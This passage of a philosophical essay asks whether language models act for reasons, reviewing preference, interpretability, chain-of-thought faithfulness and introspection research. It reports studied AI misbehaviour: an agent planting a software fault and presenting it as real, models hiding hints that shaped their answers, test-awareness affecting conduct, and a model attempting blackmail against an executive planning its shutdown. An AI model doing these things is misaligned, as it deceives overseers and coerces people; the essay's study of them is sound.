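Later studies have confirmed some of this and cast doubt on the rest. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that we should ask how choices change as the reasons get stronger or weaker. Someone who prefers saving ten people to getting a new library should also prefer saving twenty people to getting the library. The researchers took 100 of the earlier outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and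 compared every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. If a chooser is coherent, improving an outcome should never reduce the share of comparisons it wins.

In 59.5 per cent of cases, on average across 16 set-ups of recent models, the curve never fell. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and the worst was 10.1 per cent, for a model with no training after the prediction stage. This is a strict standard, because one small dip among seven results counts as failure, and most of the curves did rise overall. When Ajavi and colleagues asked for a direct comparison of two versions, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, but they didn't always stick to that judgement when the alternative was something else.

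Coherence also did not simply increase with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Letting these models reason first raised all three scores, but it lowered GLM-4.5's. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom. They did best on saving lives and species, the subject that covers an example about keeping a guest alive, and there the models that reasoned first scored 89 per cent on average.

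All these choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks, such as converting 20 or 40 numbers into Roman numerals, and then start on the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones like inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Developers probably didn't train them to avoid tedium, since customers want dull work done, so this looks like a preference that developers didn't plan.

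Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of which question to answer, as Mazeika and colleagues would predict. When the choice was between professional tasks, some of the less capable models mostly picked whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and without those models the link with capability was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues reply that choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a model that picks an option for its position isn't choosing on the options' merits.

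### Preferences that don't motivate

The study closest to the lunch test changes only what success would bring about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first worked out what seven models preferred, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving a number of people from a terminal illness. The model ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which were written for high-ranked outcomes.

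The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering no prize. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence for the denier among these experiments. A person who said she cared about saving a thousand lives, and could save them by writing a better essay, would try harder. The models' rankings were consistent but had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest and most capable models, and the models they tested may not have treated any sponsor as real, but the results still show that we can't quickly infer from coherent choices that a model acts for reasons.

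One result points the other way. When winning would pay for something harmful, the models' entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. The models may have held back to avoid helping a harmful cause, or the harmful words may have disrupted their writing, as the sight of a spider might disrupt somebody's typing. We could use the lunch test to distinguish these explanations, by telling the model that the sponsor will pay for the harmful cause whoever wins. If its writing then improves, the model had been trying not to bring the harm about, and if it doesn't, the words themselves are probably the cause.

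An objector can also say that the experiment looked for motives in the wrong place. GPT-4 steered the conversation towards bananas because it was instructed to, not because it ranked bananas above apples. So far, these tests give better evidence that language models act on goals in their instructions than that they act on general preferences about the world. A denier who thinks that borrowed goals can't give an agent reasons will welcome that, but the delivery driver in the lift has a borrowed goal too, and still acts for reasons. The guest's safety is a harder case, because the manager's instruction didn't mention it. We can't assume that the software was aiming to keep the guest safe just because it would rank a healthy guest above an ill one.

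### What the choice depends on

Suppose the lunch software passes every version of the test, keeping the noodles whenever they can't hurt the guest and canceling them whenever they can. Someone who denies that machines act for reasons may reply that this shows only what the software's choice depends on, not what it took as its reason.

Part of this reply is about the difference between an aim and a consideration. Ward and colleagues define acting *in order to* keep the guest safe, whereas the question was whether the software acted *because she is allergic*. But we can vary both. If the software keeps the noodles when they contain no peanuts, and also when the guest writes that her test results were wrong, then the allergy affects the order only where it bears on her safety. The smoke detector's response doesn't depend on anyone's safety in this way, since it would sound even in an empty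 house.

The rest of the reply repeats the recognition requirement, and the objector can answer it as before. If taking the allergy as a reason is a pattern of dispositions, these tests are a good way to find the pattern. They can also separate motives that normally go together. To find out whether the software wants the guest to be well or only to avoid complaints, we can tell it that she never complains and see whether it brings back the noodles.

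If recognition is something further that happens inside the agent, these tests can't establish it. The software might represent the guest's safety and choose the lunch accordingly, or it might have a large set of separate habits that have so far produced the same orders. Each new test rules out some sets of habits, but others will always fit the results. Ruling those out would require finding out what happens in the model between the email and the order.

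## What has been found inside language models

Nobody can reach into the manager's head, exchange her belief that a guest is allergic to peanuts for a belief that the guest is allergic to shellfish, and see what she orders. Researchers can do something quite like that to a language model. They look for an inner state that represents a fact or an aim, alter it while the model is running, and watch whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If acting for a reason depends on what causes the act, as Davidson thought, this is evidence that behaviour alone couldn't supply. An objector can argue as follows:

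1. Anything whose beliefs and favourable attitudes cause what it does, in the right way, acts for reasons.
2. Some language models contain states that represent facts and aims.
3. When researchers alter these states, the models act as we would expect if the states were beliefs and favourable attitudes.
4. So some language models probably act for reasons.

The conclusion is only probable, because states of some other kind might produce the same results.

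### How to find a state and alter it

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each list, partly by bringing in information from earlier words. The model uses the last list to compute which word is likely to come next. If the model derives along the way that satay contains peanuts, this must show up somewhere in the lists.

We can treat a list of numbers as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in that space that go with particular concepts. To find out whether the lunch software uses a state that represents peanuts, they could do this:

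1. They run the model on many texts and find a direction along which its lists lie further when peanuts are at issue.
2. They run it on the guest's email and check that the list lies far along that direction.
3. They run it again, but at a chosen layer they take away some "peanut" and add the same amount of "shellfish".
4. They let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the model now cancels the prawns instead of the noodles.
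5. They make changes of the same size in other directions, in case any disturbance would have had this effect.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a version of this method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They look for states that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. For each layer they compute

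> J = average of ∂(final list) / ∂(list at this layer)

which records how much each number in the final list would change if we nudged each number in the earlier one. They average over a thousand texts, and over the current word and all later ones. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns the final list into a score for every word, gives each word a direction of its own. Moving a list in the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more disposed to say "spider" at some point.

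To exchange two concepts, they measure the amounts *a* and *b* of each that a list contains, and swap them:

> new list = old list + (b − a) × v₁ + (a − b) × v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions. If a list contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that although Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word at a time, it sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that will end with it. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the model out of 30 million "features", and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it continued, "His hunger was like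 a starving rabbit".

At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like", which leads up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, a line about moonlight and a peaceful night became one about a green meadow. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

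Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was going to end a couplet about a soldier with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in its internal states, it ended the couplet with "morning light", so the altered plan had also changed a word before the rhyme.

The state for "rabbit" works more like an intention than a belief, because it settles where the line will end and controls the steps that lead there. The poem alone couldn't have shown this, since a lucky improviser might have written the same words. It is natural to say that the model wrote "like" in order to get to "rabbit", and picked "rabbit" partly because it rhymes. But the experiment doesn't show that the model has a favourable attitude to rhyming. The model had learned to write rhyming couplets, and the researchers didn't look for a state that made it want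 to rhyme.

Planning like this may not be common. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan. Later studies of other models, using simpler methods, got different results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could change rhymes and answers to questions by pushing the inner states of many models (*What's the plan?*). Ma and Rui found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, with more of it in larger models (*Where's the Plan?*). But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote. These results may be compatible, because a strong enough push can show that a state of this kind can control the rhyme without showing that it normally does.

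### Is there anything like a belief?

When a model is asked to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, it answered Sacramento.

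On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the step for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step works at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number, rather than that the direction for "ant" simply contains a little of the number 6.

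The same state can also serve different purposes. The same kind of swap, from France to China, made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The vacuum cleaner's dust reading lacked this flexibility. But the flexibility has limits. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

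Still, "France" isn't a belief. Someone can think about peanuts without believing that anybody is allergic to them. Gurnee and colleagues admit that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list doesn't show how the model connects them. If we found "guest", "peanut" and "allergy" in the lunch software, we might not know whether it had registered that the guest has an allergy or that she doesn't.

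Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, deal with this problem by asking what it would take for an inner state to mark whole sentences as true or false. They give four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, the state mostly marks truths as true.
- **Coherence:** it gives opposite verdicts on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the same verdict on different wordings of one claim, and sensible verdicts on combinations of claims.
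- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state does this for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in working out what to say.

They chose these standards because we can easily inspect the inside of a language model, while its behaviour is weaker evidence than a person's. They don't claim that every belief, in people or machines, must meet them.

The early evidence was discouraging. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate program, to tell from a model's inner states whether a sentence was true, and it did well on their examples. But none of those examples contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, which is about chance. A method based on coherence also failed when they added negations. Marks and Tegmark found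 in 2023 that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. These results all concern older models, and a probe's failure may show only that researchers looked in the wrong place.

The newer experiments give much better evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably relying on that state. The swaps of spiders and countries are tests of this kind. They also give some evidence of uniformity, because the model uses the same state for several sorts of question. But they change which thing the model is dealing with, not what it holds true about that thing, so they don't test coherence.

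In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model seems to come closer to judging what a user had done. The user wrote that he had taken a painkiller and his pain was gone. While the model was still reading the message, its inner states contained "safe" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000. But in this case the researchers only read the states, so we don't know what would have happened if they had swapped "dangerous" for "safe".

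So there is good evidence that language models have states that represent things and guide what they write. The evidence that these states are beliefs is weaker. It is weakest for the belief that Davidson requires, that *doing this will bring that about*, because none of these experiments isolated a state with that content.

### Is there anything like wanting?

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a report that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to choose again. States for "repeat" appeared when the reported feeling was happiness and states for "switch" when it was sadness, and swapping these states reversed the model's choice. This is good evidence of a state that settles what to do. But the researchers changed the strategy, not the liking or disliking behind it, and the instructions had told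 the model to consider repeating or switching.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to finding a lasting attitude when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 by interrupting it mid-task, asking it to reflect, and training it to answer with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to write a progress report for an agent that had looked for a fault in software, failed to find one, and planted one itself. Graders scored the reports from 0, for open admission, to 1, for presenting the planted fault as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. It also added words like "ethical" and "honestly" to the model's inner states before it began to write. When the researchers removed 176 such words from those states, the average rose to 0.22. Removing them from the model without this training made no difference.

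Taking away someone's concern for honesty would probably make her less honest, but making her forget that honesty was at issue could have the same effect. To tell a concern for honesty from the thought of honesty, we would have to test whether the state also helps a model that has been told to deceive. A true belief about what is honest would help a liar, but a concern for honesty would get in his way. The experiment didn't separate the two. In a second test, where the model played professionals with hidden instructions to mislead, removing the words undid only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model somewhat more deceptive.

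There is also evidence that a model can have something like an attitude that has little effect on what it does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer themselves, using the option it had rejected. A capitalised "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal states, and much more weakly when they used the option it preferred. Yet it went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. This fits the results of the essay competition, in which models ranked the prizes consistently but tried no harder for the ones they ranked high.

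The favourable attitude is therefore the least well supported of Davidson's conditions. The states for rhymes and strategies function in some ways like intentions, and the honesty result is suggestive, but nobody has yet identified a state that makes an outcome attractive to the model and then varied that state.

### Causing the act in the right way

The evidence about causation is much better. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its inner states. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation of "Spanish" was present in both tasks but affected the output only in the first.

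This is the distinction Davidson wanted to draw about the manager who switched to risotto only because it was cheaper. We can only infer which consideration moved her, whereas researchers can remove a consideration from a model and see whether its behavior changes.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. It never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs. Its inner states contained words like "fake" and "fictional", and in 71 per cent of the runs it wrote that the situation was a test. After researchers removed those words from its states, it wrote this in only 3 per cent of runs, and it tried blackmail in 13 out of 180. The fact that this was a test therefore seems to have been only part of what held it back, since in most of the altered runs it still refused and gave ethical grounds for doing so.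 Of all these results, this one looks most like finding a consideration in the light of which a model acted.

The swaps also help rule out wayward causes. When the software restarts, a concern about shellfish would have led to the same default order. The thought of loosening his grip unnerved the mountaineer into loosening it, but the thought of tightening it wouldn't have unnerved him into tightening it. In both cases, changing the content of the state wouldn't change the behaviour to match. In the models, swapping France for China changes the answer to Beijing, and swapping the spider for an ant changes it to 6. A mere disturbance wouldn't reliably produce the matching answer. The swaps fail often enough that this can't fully explain how the models work, but where they succeed, they are about as good as evidence of ordinary causation could be.

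### Would the replies also count against brains?

Deniers can point out that a state may carry information without being a reason the system acts on. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a probe alone, as Ma and Rui's results and the Spanish passages show. It also applies to brains, since a scan might reveal information that a person isn't using. In both cases, we can test whether the information is used by altering the state and seeing whether behavior changes, which is far easier to do in a model. A denier may then say that the model uses the information but doesn't take it as a reason. This is the recognition requirement again, and no experiment on the manager's neurons could show that the manager meets it either, unless we already knew what recognition looks like in a brain.

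Another worry is that these states have no definite content. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any list of settled facts, truth goes together with being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. A state that seems to mark truth might track one of these instead. We can never test every such possibility, but as with the robot's red state, the same problem arises for human thoughts. We settle what the manager believes by looking at everything else she says and does. We may do the same for the software, unless we accept that her beliefs have no definite content either.

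Researchers also choose the labels. Lindsey and colleagues sorted features into groups by hand and called some of them "rabbit", although they did this before measuring the effects of altering the features. Gurnee and colleagues leave less to judgement, because their method takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. But it can name only what fits into a single unit of that vocabulary, and some of the readings make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues also had to decide which words counted as being about ethics or about tests. Neuroscientists label cells in much the same way. A bad label doesn't stop a state from having its effects, but it can make "the model thought it was being tested" sound better established than "removing these 28 or so words changed what the model did".

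Independent checks would help, since Anthropic was studying its own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that the study changed partly in response to their questions. The study borrows from a theory of the human brain, according to which a thought becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues find something similar in the models but don't claim that the whole theory applies to them. They also take no position on whether the models experience anything, so a denier who thinks that only conscious beings act for reasons can accept all their results.

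The most serious reply is that most of these experiments end after a word or a line, while the lunch takes an hour. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that their examples show only that certain mechanisms exist. The honesty test used long records of an agent's work, but the model only had to write a short report at the end. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable over time. The states may not last. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals followed by a list of colours, the animals had largely disappeared from its inner states within a few words.

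People lose track of things too. The manager doesn't think about peanuts for the whole hour, but she remembers the allergy when she looks at the menu. A model can also bring information back when a question calls for it. In one experiment, the length of a line of text appeared in the model's states only when a question required that number. The lunch software could read the allergy in its file each time it had to choose a dish. Nobody has shown, by altering its states, whether it would do so reliably through a long and messy job. We have no such experiments on people either, but we have a lifetime of watching one another carry out plans. For machines, then, the reply is a fair warning against generalising from couplets, but it will stop being persuasive if the same methods work on longer tasks.

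## The reasons models give for what they do

Reading the software's chain of thought may be an easier way to find out why it changed the order than altering its inner states. The allergy appears there before the software cancels the noodles, and if the manager later asks why it cancelled them, it will give the allergy as the reason.

That looks like practical reasoning we can observe. An objector can say that something acts for reasons if it weighs considerations in words, acts on its conclusion and can tell us afterwards what decided the matter, which is usually all we ask of one another.

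The argument works only if the reasons a model states are connected to what it does. A program could print the same sentences but order risotto because it was first on the menu. Researchers call a stated reason faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the behaviour, and they have found that models' stated reasons are often unfaithful.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models reasoning problems with cues that favoured a particular answer. In some prompts the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an expert supposedly preferred one of the options. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) reports that the models' answers shifted systematically towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought never mentioned the cues.

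Later reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or included in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, its chains of thought still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

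Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions with and without each of the six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, more than a quarter of those that contained one. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these runs, so the low rates of 2025 aren't inherent to reasoning models. The figures are imprecise, though. Three ways of classifying the same runs gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, no doubt partly because it is often unclear whether a passing reference to a hint amounts to admitting its influence.

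By a count of keywords, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves most things out. Either way, someone who asks such a model for its reasons may get a worse account than the one in its chain of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint while writing that they saw none in the question.

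Models can give unfaithful reasons even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer yes to both "Do the noodles cost more than the risotto?" and "Does the risotto cost more than the noodles?", with a plausible calculation each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

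These results show that a model's explanation can be fluent without being true, but they don't show that the model had no reason for its answer. An expert's preference for option C is a reason to answer C, and a student who trusted the expert would be answering C for that reason even if she hid it from the examiner. A pattern in the position of earlier answers looks more like a mere cause, such as the cold air that switches on a thermostat, although a student might exploit the pattern on purpose. To show that an explanation is unfaithful, researchers have to find something else that affected the answer, and it takes further argument to decide whether that was a reason or only a cause.

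### Editing the chain of thought

An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a colleague recommends the risotto, and the manager checks that it contains no nuts and orders it. If she says she chose it because it has no nuts, she leaves out her colleague's recommendation, but what she says may well be true. To find out, we would need to know whether she would still have ordered it if it had contained nuts.

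Researchers can test a model's stated reasons in a similar way, by editing the chain of thought before the model acts. The chain of thought goes back into the model as input, so it can be part of the cause of what the model does, whereas an explanation given after an action cannot have caused it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues truncated Claude models' chains of thought, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. Young reports that they found the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

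*RFEval* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. A model's reasoning is faithful if it fits the answer, both before and after someone inserts contrary reasoning, and if the insertion changes either the later reasoning or the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, under which the answer must change to one the researchers worked out in advance. If we replaced "peanuts" with "shellfish" in the software's chain of thought, for example, the software should keep the noodles and avoid the prawns.

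Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, edited the reasoning of an agent that moves around a nine-by-nine grid, where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. At each step the model sees the whole grid, writes a chain of thought and moves one square. The researchers interrupted the chain at various points and made the model choose a move immediately, to measure how likely each move was at that point.

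In one experiment, researchers took 396 pairs of situations in which the model had made different moves, and gave it the grid from one situation with the beginning of its reasoning from the other. Its choice mostly followed the reasoning. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much text they borrowed, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the grid. A denier who says that models decide by some hidden process and then write a pleasing explanation has to account for why changing the written reasoning changes the decision.

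Another of their results favours the objector less. They added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice of move was correct. When the probability of the move it eventually made was still below 0.7, this sentence switched its choice every time. Even when the probability was 0.95 or more, it did so in 62.5 per cent of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6 per cent of the time. But the added sentence gave no reason for the move. If someone inserts "seafood is the right choice" into the lunch software's chain of thought and it orders seafood, this shows that the software is suggestible, not that it responds to reasons. Inserting a false statement about what is in the seafood would be a better test.

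The timing is also a problem for the objector. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the chain of thought. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where in the text the model committed to a move. In all but one of these, its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the later text therefore goes over a choice the model has already made, but that doesn't make the text a fabrication. The manager may know by the middle of the menu that she will choose the risotto and still read to the end in case something changes her mind. Similarly, one sentence could often overturn the model's choice.

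Some failures were simpler. In three cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked its way, yet chose to walk into the wall. If the manager told us that the noodles contain peanuts and then served them to the guest, we would doubt that she was acting on what she had told us. Okcu and colleagues had less success when they edited the model's inner states. Pushing those states in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push did. As they point out, this shows only that these edits failed, not that the model doesn't use the states.

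A forced choice gives the model no chance to read over the altered reasoning and object to it, so it leaves open whether the model would have noticed the change. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) reports that recent models are mediocre at noticing such changes, often doing no better than chance, and are no better at it with their own chains of thought than with another model's. So whatever part the text plays in producing the action, the model has no special authority on what it was thinking a moment ago.

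### Planting a thought

Someone who tells us what she had in mind doesn't normally work it out by reading her own notes. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could report on their inner states without relying on text they had already produced. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the main experiment, which goes roughly like this:

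1. Record the model's inner state as it prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for other words. The remainder stands for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the concept to its inner states while it answers.
4. Count the answer as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, identifies the concept, and reports the thought *before* naming the concept.

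The last requirement matters because a model that had started talking about bread could infer from its own words that somebody had tampered with it. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never claimed to detect a thought, though some versions with different training gave many false alarms. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards agreement.

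The models' reports sometimes depend on the state they describe, but usually the models fail to report that state correctly. In one trial where the injected concept was the ocean, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may be inventing any further description of what the thought was like. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may perform differently.

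Knowing why you did something takes much more than detecting a thought of bread. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing such knowledge. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the inner states that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intended.

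A denier may say that this only shows how easy it is to fool the model, since the experimenter supplied both the word and the thought. But a person would presumably be fooled in the same way if a surgeon could plant the thought of bread just before the word came out of her mouth. The model's answer about whether it had meant to say "bread" depended on what had been going on inside it beforehand, and not only on whether the word looked odd, as an honest report of an intention should. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model can report *why* it intended something. The hint experiments bear more directly on that question, since researchers planted a consideration, such as an expert's preference, and the models often failed to mention it.

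Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate. This is less damaging than it sounds. The manager doesn't know how her brain recognised the word "peanut" in the email, but she can still know that the allergy was her reason.

### People who give the wrong reasons

People's explanations of themselves are not always much better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. Some people in the studies didn't know that something had affected their response, and some were unaware of the thing itself, or even of the response. Nisbett and Wilson thought that these people explain themselves much as an onlooker would, from general ideas about what usually causes what. Critics have disputed how limited our access is, and a reanalysis of one of the later studies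 found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them.

Almost thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that everybody cited the article but no programme of experiments was continuing its work. They had already found a way to continue it in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), where they asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. Participant and researcher faced each other across a table with two photographs of women between them, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs after the choice. Participants failed to notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

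The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later version with jam and tea, participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers had replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. In the faces experiment, the researchers found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices, according to the British Psychological Society. Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so.

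Suppose a participant picks the woman in the left-hand photograph because she looks kind. He is then handed the other photograph and says he has always liked dark hair. That can't have been his reason, since the woman he picked is blonde. He still picked her for a reason, and his explanation shows only that he is an unreliable witness to his own choice. The same is true of a model whose chain of thought leaves out the hint.

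This is also a problem for a weaker recognition requirement, on which an agent acts for a reason if it would cite the consideration afterwards and stand by it. The participant sincerely cites the dark hair as his reason and stands by it, though it had nothing to do with his choice. He may not mention the kind face, which was the actual basis for his choice.

The comparison with people doesn't establish that machines act for reasons. We have plenty of other grounds for thinking that people do, so an occasional false explanation does little to weaken that view. But the language model's explanation was supposed to be the evidence that it acts for reasons. As the imitation hypothesis implies, a model trained on people's explanations will produce plausible ones whether or not it has reasons. The denier is right about this, so an objector can't rely on the lunch software's explanation. He has to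 show that the order changes when the allergy does, or when cancelling the noodles would no longer protect anyone. The chain of thought helps him mainly because researchers can intervene there too.

### Being held to what you say

So far, giving a reason has meant reporting what moved you. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (2015) argues that when you assert something, including a reason, you also take on a commitment. You become responsible for whatever follows from your claim, and if someone challenges it, you may have to give reasons to show that you are entitled to it. People who talk to each other keep a kind of score of what each person is committed to and what each is entitled to say.

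Suppose the software tells the manager that it cancelled the noodles because a guest is allergic to peanuts. If that is a real assertion, it changes the score in several ways:

- The software is now committed to the claim that the guest shouldn't eat satay with peanut sauce, even if satay has never come up.
- If the manager doubts the allergy, the software has to back up its claim, for example by pointing to the guest's email.
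- It can't be entitled to say that everyone at the lunch can safely eat peanuts unless it takes back what it said about the guest.

Keil said that reasons exist only for those who take part in the practice of giving and accepting them, but left it unclear what a machine would have to do to take part. Brandom's account supplies an answer, which Muhammad tried out in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, using a single conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. The model had written that AI boyfriends and girlfriends can give isolated people "genuine comfort" and that banning them would be disproportionate. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies show these companions make users more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claims, and said that bans would be easier to defend if the harms were severe. But it never said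 that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its position without clearly doing so.

This criticism seems unfair to the model. It had seen no studies, and a careful person asked to consider imaginary evidence would also give a conditional answer. Muhammad argues more convincingly that Claude is not bound in any robust sense by what it said earlier. People also hedge and forget what they said, but others can remind them the next day and insist that they defend it or take it back.

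To meet the standard, the lunch software would have to do more than apologize when the guest writes that her test results were wrong. It would have to withdraw the claim that she is allergic and anything that rested on it, such as a warning it had sent to the caterer. The withdrawal would have to last, so that next month's order no longer avoided peanuts on her account. The software would also have to stand by claims it was still entitled to, rather than give them up whenever somebody typed that they were wrong. And it would have to keep track of what others had claimed. If the caterer called the sauce nut-free on Monday and listed peanuts among its ingredients on Tuesday, the software should ask which was true before ordering anything.

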